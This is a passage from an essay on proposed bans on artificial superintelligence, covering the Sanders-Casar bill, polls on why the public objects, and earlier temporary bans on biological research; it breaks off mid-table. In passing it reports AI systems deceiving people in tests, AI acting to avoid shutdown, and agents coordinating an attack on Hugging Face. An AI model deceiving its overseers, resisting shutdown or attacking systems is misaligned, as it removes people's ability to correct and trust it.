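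Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the statement's vagueness by comparing it with the campaign against child labour. People called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and lawmakers worked out the details. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice. Anyone who turns the demand into law has to decide exactly what it forbids and for how long, as Sanders and Casar tried to do.

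### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This is ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, so the treaty is stricter on the size of training runs, though the halt it proposes is temporary.

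The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The condition for ending the pause is more administrative than scientific. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the staff, while an administration that favored AI could hire quickly and write lenient rules.

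The permanent ban has no counterpart to this. In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar would have the new agency monitor the most advanced AI systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. They don't ask it to decide when a superintelligence would be safe enough to build. Stan's account of the bill's text doesn't mention any clause that would end the ban either. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

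The sponsors' reasons are almost all about control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says the heads of the AI companies admit that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping them. The announcement describes the attack on Hugging Face, including messages the agents sent one another, and says the companies have broken earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Casar wants Congress to ban systems "too powerful to control".

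The engineer could have written all of this. But it supports a ban only while people can't control such systems, and the sponsors don't claim that control will always be impossible. The promises they accuse the companies of breaking were also conditional. OpenAI, for example, had said it would halt development of a system if it could not operate the system safely and did not have safeguards in place.

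Casar also gives a reason that fits a long ban better. In the 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as AI that nobody controls. If a tyrant owned a perfectly aligned superintelligence, its obedience would be the problem, and alignment research would make things worse.

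The sponsors compare the prison terms they propose with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and this comparison supports Casar's point. The law forbids private citizens to make atomic bombs because the bombs would work, not because they might malfunction, and nobody expects a discovery in physics to make the law unnecessary. People can support this law without thinking that splitting the atom is a sin.

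The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a superintelligence might have many good uses, unlike a nuclear bomb in a private garage. Governments also keep nuclear weapons themselves, so the comparison would support strict rules about who may own a superintelligence, and perhaps a public monopoly. To justify a ban on anyone ever having one, the sponsors would also need to argue that no government or institution could be trusted with it.

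Sanders also appeals to consent, saying that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity. Like the Future of Life Institute's statement, this argument supports a ban that the public can lift.

### Banning what is too capable or what nobody can control

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined it as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which could easily be modified to do so. Under the definition in the 23 September release, according to Orlando Advocate, a system must be one that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

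The earlier wording would have covered much more than what most people call superintelligence, including systems that only equalled people at many things. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the earlier wording could have required the new agency to supervise Astra's destruction.

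The later wording is narrower, but doesn't specify which humans a machine must exceed. Companies might build a machine that exceeds an average person fairly soon, but they are further from one that exceeds the best expert in each field. The conditional ban in the Future of Life Institute's statement covers systems that significantly outperform *all* humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks, so the permanent ban covers weaker machines.

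Both versions also have a second definition of superintelligence. In the later version, this covers any system with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The word "or" joins the two definitions, so a system that meets either is illegal. Neither definition requires the system to be out of control or inclined to do harm.

Sanders described the ban differently when he announced it. In a post that Axios quotes, he called superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", which makes both intelligence and the ability to escape human control part of the description.

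Suppose somebody in 2060 designs a machine that exceeds people in most domains, and every expert agrees that its operators can correct it or switch it off at any time. Sanders's permanent ban wouldn't cover this machine, because it doesn't fit his description of a superintelligence, but it does meet the bill's definition, so its makers could go to prison for 20 years.

Under Sanders's description, the ban would stop applying to a machine once people could control it, so "never" implicitly means "not until people can control it." Under the bill's definition, the ban would continue even after the danger that justified it had gone. The sponsors' bill therefore contains a much stronger ban than the one they defend.

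The campaigns and bills have a good practical reason to define superintelligence by capability. An inspector can test how well a machine performs a set of tasks, but may have no reliable way to find out whether people will be able to control it. If the law covered only uncontrollable machines, a company could insist that its machine was controllable, and the government might discover the truth too late. Speed limits similarly apply to careful drivers as well as reckless ones, because police can measure speed more easily than care.

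This explains why a law might ban controllable machines along with uncontrollable ones, but not why the ban should be permanent. If researchers found a reliable way to test whether people could control a machine, governments would no longer need to use the machine's capability as a substitute for that test.

The bill also covers machines that fall short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists the last of these as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds less strict than a ban. The difference matters because AI systems have already deceived people in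 tests, and a ban on every system able to do so might stop much of the industry. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill was also aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

### Supporters who don't say "never"

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but their reasons are more limited than its wording. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he said only that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher,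 said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that we shouldn't be playing such games.

Both men support a permanent ban but give reasons for a conditional one. Someone who thinks the next ten years are dangerous may reasonably prefer a ban that lasts too long to no ban, especially if no other bill is available. But Cerón Uribe believes superintelligence could go extremely right, so he has a reason to want the ban to end some day, since a permanent ban would prevent the good outcome as well as the bad one.

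Opponents of the bill emphasise the benefits people would lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families. Casar partly addressed this objection at the bill's launch, saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But those breakthroughs would have to come from existing AI and AI below the limit. If only a superintelligence could cure some disease, the bill would rule out that cure permanently, whereas a conditional ban would only delay it.

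The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the ban. Roll Call quotes the alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, as wanting "a more measured approach".

### A ban that Congress could repeal

The best defence of the word "permanent" is that it means very little in an American statute, because Congress can repeal any law it passes. Sanders and Casar therefore don't need to guess now what the evidence for safety will look like. If people learn to build superintelligence safely in 2060, the Congress of that year can change the law, and it will know far more than Sanders and Casar could have known when they wrote it.

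Another of Sanders's bills strengthens this defence. In March 2026 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The bill's title includes this condition for lifting the measure, which is that Congress pass another law. Congress would also have to pass a law to end the permanent ban on superintelligence, so the temporary measure and the permanent one would end in almost the same way.

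Leaving out a condition for lifting the ban may even make the ban harder for AI companies to overturn. If a department could lift it by declaring a superintelligence safe, the companies would have every reason to pressure the few officials who decide, whereas a repeal would require a public debate and a vote. Sanders might worry about that vote too, since he complained at the bill's launch that AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections.

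The word "permanent" still has some effect, though. The data-centre bill sets out what a future Congress is supposed to do before construction resumes. The superintelligence ban gives no such guidance, so an opponent of repeal in 2060 could say that the law was always meant to last. Repeal would also need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A minority of senators who opposed superintelligence on moral grounds could therefore keep the ban in force even after everyone with a technical objection had withdrawn it. A minority of the public could do the same under the Future of Life Institute's statement if "strong" buy-in meant two-thirds support.

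Sanders and Casar could remove most of this difficulty by adding one sentence to their bill, instructing the department to report every few years on whether people could control a superintelligence and whether Congress should reconsider the ban. Congress would still make the decision, and researchers would know what they had to show. Someone who objected only to loss of control would have no reason to oppose the addition.

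A treaty would be harder to change than a law. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders told the Associated Press that he envisioned something like Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty they signed in 1987 to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States left it in 2019.

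The superintelligence bill had no number when Roll Call covered it on 23 September, and no committee hearing or vote seems to have followed. The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back both houses in the November elections.

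## What the public objects to

The engineer and the teacher would both tell a pollster that they oppose superintelligence, so a poll with only that question would record the same opinion for both. Asking how long a ban should last helps a little, but people can want a permanent ban for either technical or moral reasons. To distinguish these reasons, pollsters have to ask what people would think of superintelligence if it worked as intended.

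### How many people say "never"

The best-known figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute published the poll alongside its call for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result. The pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and added that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

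The headline figure was that 64% of people were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI. This combines two answers that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported separately: 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

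Reports often merge the "never" and "not until it's safe" answers. Fortune (2025) wrote that 64% thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, which counts everyone who said "never" as a supporter of a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute's press release did the same, but its longer summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), includes both answers. The same share, 64%, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, in response to a separate question.

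The other widely quoted figure is that only 5% wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That may be true, but the 95% includes about 11% who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, and everyone who was undecided.

The poll also asked about "expert-level AI", which would only match skilled human experts, and 17% said nobody should ever develop it. Nearly twice as many said "never" to AI that surpasses people. The teacher objects to a mind *above* our own, so her opposition would start at that point too. But the engineer's might as well, since a machine that outthinks people is harder to control.

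There are a few hints of moral objections elsewhere in the results. When the pollsters offered curing diseases as a reason to develop expert-level AI, 83% called it a good reason and 8% a bad one. When they offered "ending disease, aging, and death" as a reason to develop superhuman AI, 22% called it a bad one. Some of those people may believe that humans ought to die eventually. But the pollsters' six reasons against superhuman AI did not include the view that making it is wrong in itself, so the teacher had no way to give her reason.

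People who scored higher on a quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to be "not bought in" (72% of high scorers and 49% of low scorers). This might suggest that opposition comes from understanding the risks rather than from a dislike of the unfamiliar, but the quiz partly measured whether people had heard about alarming AI behavior, since it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

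The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or a hands-off approach. This fits the earlier poll, in which "never" was also a minority view. But the June poll was about advanced AI in general, and it recorded what voters wanted governments to do, not their reasons.

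### Forbidding something whatever its risks and benefits

Psychologists come closer to the success test by asking whether people would forbid something no matter how great its benefits and how small its risks. They call people who say yes "absolute" or "consequence-insensitive" opponents.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, put this question to Americans in the summer of 2013. They recruited 1,022 people who matched the population on age, gender and income. After they excluded those who failed an attention check or contradicted themselves, 803 remained.

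Of these, 515 people (64%) opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 366 of the opponents (71%, or 46% of the final sample) agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The survey also asked whether allowing a little was as wrong as allowing twice as much, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved. About 80% of people answered all three questions the same way, so the result doesn't depend much on how any one question was worded.

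Scott and colleagues also described people eating genetically modified food, such as a woman eating tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh, and asked participants how disgusted they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. This looks like the repugnance that Kass wrote about, though disgust at eating something may not carry over to superintelligence.

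Absolute opposition seems to be even more common in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in three countries for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* and classed 93% of French opponents and 87% of German opponents as consequence-insensitive.

These percentages are so high that many people probably meant only that they strongly disapproved. When Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% were absolutely opposed, but it's hard to believe that nearly three quarters of Americans would let a city starve to save some dolphins. Scott and colleagues also point out that many opponents of modified food probably eat it regularly, since American packaged food is full of modified corn and soybeans, and that people often break rules they call absolute.

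### Measuring aversion to playing God

The teacher might say that building superintelligence is playing God. Waytz and Young (2019) ran seven studies on how this idea affects people's judgements in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable each one was. The second group tended to give lower ratings to the procedures that the first group rated higher for playing God (the correlation was −0.50).

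Waytz and Young then wrote a scale of seven statements, such as "playing God is morally wrong", and tested whether it predicted how people donated to charity. They gave 306 people 30 cents each to divide between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. One used golden rice, which is genetically modified to supply the vitamin, and participants read that this was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with a stronger aversion to playing God still tended to give more of the money to the other charity, although the effect was small.

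Another study came close to separating this aversion from fear of risk. Waytz and Young described an established medical practice with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. People still rated the new practice as slightly more like playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less acceptable. They may have suspected that it had undiscovered risks. But another group, who read about old and new ways of sentencing drug offenders, found the new way more acceptable, so people weren't simply wary of anything untried.

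The aversion to playing God also seems easier to shift than a belief in a fixed limit should be. Some participants spent a few minutes writing about a time when they or someone else had played God. One described catching bugs in the garden as a child and deciding which ones to kill. Afterwards, they judged the 19 procedures slightly more acceptable than people who had written about cooking a meal did.

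The scale may not distinguish the teacher from the engineer, because both could say that building superintelligence is playing God. Waytz and Young borrow the science writer Philip Ball's description of playing God as people "assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control". The teacher thinks superintelligence is beyond our station, and the engineer thinks it is beyond our ability to control. None of the studies asked about superintelligence. The nearest example was autonomous military drones, for which the link between playing God and moral disapproval was weaker than for vaccines.

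### Moral opposition to AI

Yoel Inbar later joined a team that used the questions about absolute opposition to study attitudes toward AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint revised several times since 2025, reports surveys of representative samples of Americans on particular uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said the consequences would make no difference to their view.

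Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the researchers' summary that a majority of "AI opponents" would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. This is a majority of opponents, not of the public. Even for a use that 44% of people opposed, a majority of the opponents could be less than a quarter of the population.

The answers predicted behaviour. The researchers contacted participants again 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help. People whose moral opposition was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average person and someone more opposed than five people in six) used AI 42% less. Opponents were therefore willing to give up some of that help, though someone who merely distrusted AI might also have avoided it.

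The researchers also found that one general attitude explained people's answers better than separate views about each use did. That attitude might extend to superintelligence, but they didn't ask about it. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to write love letters could have no view on machines designing batteries, or could want both banned.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asks people for their reasons and labels their written answers as cost-benefit or rule-based reasoning. But according to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people who opposed AI on moral grounds usually defended their view in practical terms. If so, sorting written reasons would often misclassify moral objections as practical ones.

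Asking people whether they agree with a moral principle has the opposite problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, measured opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agreed with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could agree because they expect the weapons to shoot the wrong people. According to the paper, identifying such people would require questions that vary how well the weapons perform.

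### People who don't accept the premise

A question about absolute opposition works only if people accept its premise. In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) think most don't. They reanalysed the data on genetically modified food and found that the more dangerous absolute opponents thought it was, the more they wanted laws against it. The link was at least as strong among them as among other opponents. If absolute opponents didn't care about risk, their beliefs about it should not have affected how much they wanted those laws.

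Gray and Schein compare the question with asking whether we should prohibit child prostitution however great the benefits. Almost everyone would say yes because of the harm to children, and would find it impossible to imagine the benefits. Gray and Schein argue that opponents of modified food likewise can't really imagine a harmless version, so they answer about the harmful one they believe in.

The reanalysis casts doubt on how many opponents are indifferent to risk, but it doesn't show that none are. Someone who thinks a thing is wrong in itself may come to believe it is dangerous too, because people tend to judge risks by their feelings, as Scott and colleagues point out. Gray and Schein's example also shows that an objection can be about harm and still be absolute. Nozick's rule against killing an innocent person exists to protect that person, and it still applies when breaking it would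 benefit others.

Persuasion experiments haven't settled the matter. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues showed some people ten arguments for genetic modification, including that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments before stating their view and 35% among those who read them afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lack of a clear effect could mean that people don't care about the benefits or that they don't believe in them.

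A poll from March 2026 shows the same ambiguity for AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a person to help read their medical scans, even if an AI tool were proven to make fewer mistakes. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of distrust. He may be right, but Weizenbaum would also have wanted a person to do some tasks, without doubting the machine's accuracy.

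Superintelligence makes the problem worse. Few people have reason to think modified tomatoes could kill everybody, but many have heard that superintelligence might. Some experts believe nobody could ever show that it won't. The standard wording also asks people to suppose that the risks are "minor", not that there are none. The engineer might think even a minor risk of extinction is too much to impose on everyone. She would then agree that superintelligence should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks, and psychologists would record her as an absolute opponent even though she has a failure objection.

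### The question that would settle it

A better question would rule out the risk and specify whose intentions the machine follows. It could read: "Suppose everyone knew for certain that a superhuman AI would do what its makers intended, that they intended it to benefit everybody, and that people could switch it off at any time. Should the law still forbid building it?"

No poll seems to have asked whether people oppose superintelligence because it might fail technically or because they think building it is morally wrong. The Future of Life Institute's poll came closest. It let people choose development once superintelligence was confirmed to be safe, but it didn't ask those who chose "never" whether such a confirmation would change their minds.

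Their answers could considerably change how these figures should be read. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 18 of the 30 people in every hundred who said "never" would allow a machine that they knew would work. Those 18 would have the engineer's objection, and would have said "never" because they thought nobody could meet the condition. Suppose also that 6 of the 34 who wanted proof of safety would still forbid the machine once they had it. Then 18 people in every hundred would object even to a machine that they knew would work. They would be the other 12 who said "never" and the 6 who had seemed to want only safety.

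A survey would also have to find out who had accepted the premise that the machine was certain to work. The simplest way is to ask people afterwards whether they had really imagined such a machine. Another is to ask half of them the same question about something that hardly anyone considers sacred, such as a new painkiller. If 10% would forbid a painkiller that everyone knew to be safe and effective, a similar share of those who would forbid the AI may be rejecting the premise or not reading carefully. The true share could be larger, since a safe painkiller is easier to imagine than a safe superintelligence.

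People who still said yes would also need to be asked what would change their minds. Some might accept the machine after a fair vote, which would suggest that they objected to not being consulted. Others might fear that people would stop governing themselves. The teacher would probably say that nothing could change their mind.

The answers would matter to anyone who wants a ban to last until the public strongly supports lifting it. If lifting the ban required the support of two thirds of the public, and all of the 30% who say "never" kept that view whatever the evidence, about 95% of everyone else would have to support lifting it.

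## Whether earlier temporary bans were lifted

Some people who worry about superintelligence still oppose a pause because they expect it to become permanent. Others distrust temporary bans because they expect them to lapse once the public stops paying attention. Nobody has banned superintelligence, so neither group has a direct precedent. But since the 1970s scientists and governments have stopped several kinds of biological research, usually stating conditions for resuming it, and we can check whether the research resumed.

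### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They often put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until there was a better assessment of the hazards or an adequate way to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee was objecting to a risk of technical failure, and it set conditions for ending the pause. Scientists seem to have complied with the request.

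The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The safest experiments needed only the ordinary precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat, disinfecting contaminated materials promptly, and not eating, drinking or smoking. The most dangerous experiments allowed needed airlocks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, a shower for everyone who left, and bacteria that could not multiply outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including any with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

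Berg and colleagues wrote that "few, if any, believe that this methodology is free from any risk", and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria would survive in the outside world. The researchers had met only half of the 1974 condition, because they thought they could contain the new organisms but couldn't say how dangerous they were. This offers limited comfort to the engineer who wrote to the newspaper, since she doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

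The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, turned the recommendations into rules in 1976. In one test of the danger, researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s scientists could ask for approval to do even the experiments it had once prohibited. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

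The public had little part in any of this, except in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its mayor, who worried publicly about incurable diseases and monsters, persuaded the city council to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed eight residents, including a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer, to review the research. After hearing both sides for several months, they recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977. This small example shows that people who are alarmed by a technology at first can examine it and then consent to it.

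### A board that nobody reappointed

A temporary ban can also last longer than intended. In 1975 the United States government decided not to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed each proposal. The board advised in 1979 that such research could be ethically acceptable, but officials did not act on its advice. The board's funding ended in 1980, and no administration appointed another. The rule still required the board's review, so the government funded no IVF research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

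Nobody had argued for an eighteen-year ban on public funding for IVF research. Private clinics could continue their work, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981, so patients lost publicly funded research but still had access to IVF. A ban that also covered private work would have harmed them much more. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause on advanced AI would cover private companies, and it could drag on in the same way if nobody staffed the new department.

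### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and gave an advisory commission 90 days to study the question. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) devotes whole chapters to religion and ethics, but the commission's members agreed chiefly because the technique was too dangerous for the child. They recommended that Congress pass a law against creating a child by cloning, which would expire after three to five years unless renewed.

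The Clinton administration's draft bill made more provision for ending its ban than most temporary bans do. Four and a half years after the law passed, the commission would have to report on the state of the science, the ethical issues and whether the prohibition should continue.

ETC Group, a campaigning organisation then known as RAFI, called the proposed five-year ban a "placebo ban" and said that "a five year ban is no ban at all". It expected the outcry to fade while the biotechnology industry got its product ready.

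Congress passed no ban at all, temporary or permanent. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, under Leon Kass, unanimously recommended banning the cloning of children with no expiry date. Its members thought that cloning would be wrong even if it were safe, partly for the reasons Kass had given in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. They also argued that the safety objection might never go away, because researchers could find out whether cloning was safe for children only by trying it on children. (People who think that only a working superintelligence could show whether superintelligence is safe are making much the same argument.)

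Nearly everyone in Washington wanted to forbid cloned babies, but they could not agree on a law. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003 that failed in the Senate, mainly because they also covered cloning embryos for research. Many supporters refused to drop that part. The New Atlantis' *Part Five*, a set of recommendations on cloning, helps explain why, since it calls both kinds of cloning "inherently unethical".

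RAFI had feared that temporary bans would fade away, but California and Israel both extended their bans on human cloning. California roughly followed the commission's suggestion. It banned human cloning for five years in 1997, had a committee study the question, and made the ban permanent in 2002. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1999 and renewed it in 2004 and 2009.

When the temporary bans on cloning in California and Israel came up for renewal, both kept them, but cloning was still dangerous, so the original objection still applied. Even in 2018, Chinese scientists had to transfer 79 cloned embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two live monkeys. We don't know what California and Israel would have done if cloning had become safe, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem that temporary bans become permanent.

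### Heritable gene editing

In 2012 scientists described a method called CRISPR, which made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. If doctors edit an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. An international summit in Washington in December 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until both researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. The biologist David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, led the summit's organising committee.

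The 2015 conditions are almost identical to the two in the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence.

Scientific bodies soon disagreed about whether the public had to consent. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies said trials to prevent serious disease might be acceptable under strict oversight. It asked for continuing public discussion but no longer required broad agreement beforehand. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He went to prison for three years. A second summit, held the week of his announcement, called his work irresponsible but said it was time to define a path towards proper trials.

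In 2019 Paul Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself whether to allow it, provided its society broadly agreed. They said explicitly that they did not want a permanent ban. A third summit in 2023 found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for another ten years, until 2035. Later that year a start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe.

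Nobody has lifted the pause, which seems reasonable on safety grounds alone, since editing can still damage DNA in unintended places. But nobody has said how to measure broad agreement or who would announce that society had reached it, so a company that solved the technical problems would have nobody to ask whether it could proceed.

In December 2015 the US Congress added a clause to its annual spending bill that forbids the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical treatments, to consider any application involving embryos with deliberate heritable changes. The clause lasts only a year, but Congress has kept renewing it. When a House subcommittee left it out in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks. The clause sets no conditions for lifting the ban, and it stops the agency from examining the evidence that might persuade Congress to drop it.

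Britain, by contrast, lifted its ban on a related technique. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few genes of their own, and faults in these genes can kill a child. Doctors can avoid this by combining the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. A girl born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so this change is also heritable. British law forbade the treatment, but in 2008 Parliament gave itself a way to allow it later. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, had experts review the safety evidence three times and consulted the public. Church leaders objected, but the House of Commons voted to allow the treatment in 2015, by 382 to 128. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through it.

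American families with the same disease can't have the treatment at home because the spending clause covers it. The science is the same in both countries, but only Britain had an institution responsible for judging it. Riley and Merrill's *Regulating Reproductive Genetics* compared American bioethics commissions with the British authority and found that American attempts at broad national regulation of reproductive technology had largely failed.

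### Mirror bacteria

The most recent call not to build something, and probably the closest to the engineer's letter, came in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts, and chemists can already make some of the right-handed versions. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

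Some of the 38 had been trying to build mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the work. The group's objection was entirely about failure. They said nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not trust containment, which had been the basis for ending the pause in 1975. They still wanted to allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

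The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so their request not to make one has hardly held anyone back yet. The request has no expiry date, and nobody has been assigned to decide when to lift it, so it could easily become permanent. But few people would mind, since chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

### Whether safety stood in for a moral objection

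If people cited safety only because it was a respectable reason for these bans, evidence of safety would not have ended them, and it might not end a ban on superintelligence either. The people involved left some evidence of whether safety was their real reason.

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. Critics have complained about this ever since, but the omission makes it hard to argue that the pause was really a moral objection. The researchers wanted to do the experiments and went back to them as soon as they thought they could. When religious leaders complained to President Carter in 1980, the work had been under way for years.

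The cloning commission is a better candidate. Baptist Press, citing the *Washington Post*, reported in June 1997 that its members had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns". This suggests that some of them had other objections and chose the one they all shared. But that isn't deception. People who agree on one reason often sign a document that gives only that reason, and the commission said openly that other ethical questions needed much more public discussion.

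Francis Collins, who directed the NIH, said in April 2015 that people almost universally regarded altering human embryos for use in pregnancy as a line that should not be crossed. His reasons included safety, the lack of consent from future generations, and the lack of good medical uses. But in 2019 he backed the call for a temporary moratorium. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that a temporary ban was the most he could get.

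The New Atlantis, by contrast, starts with its moral objections to cloning and then adds the danger to the child. Most of its case still applies under the success test.

So safety seems to have been a minimum requirement that people with different views could accept, more than a disguise for other objections. Once a technology meets that requirement, the group splits, as it did over mitochondrial donation in Britain. Some of those who had waited for the evidence voted yes, the bishops did not change their minds, and Parliament voted to allow the procedure.

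### What the lifted bans had in common

Whether a conditional ban ends may depend on whether anyone can check the condition, whether some body has the authority to say it has been met, and whether enough people want the product.

| Ban | Condition that someone could check | Body able to lift it | Strong demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Partly | Yes, the researchers themselves | Yes | Mostly lifted in 1975 |
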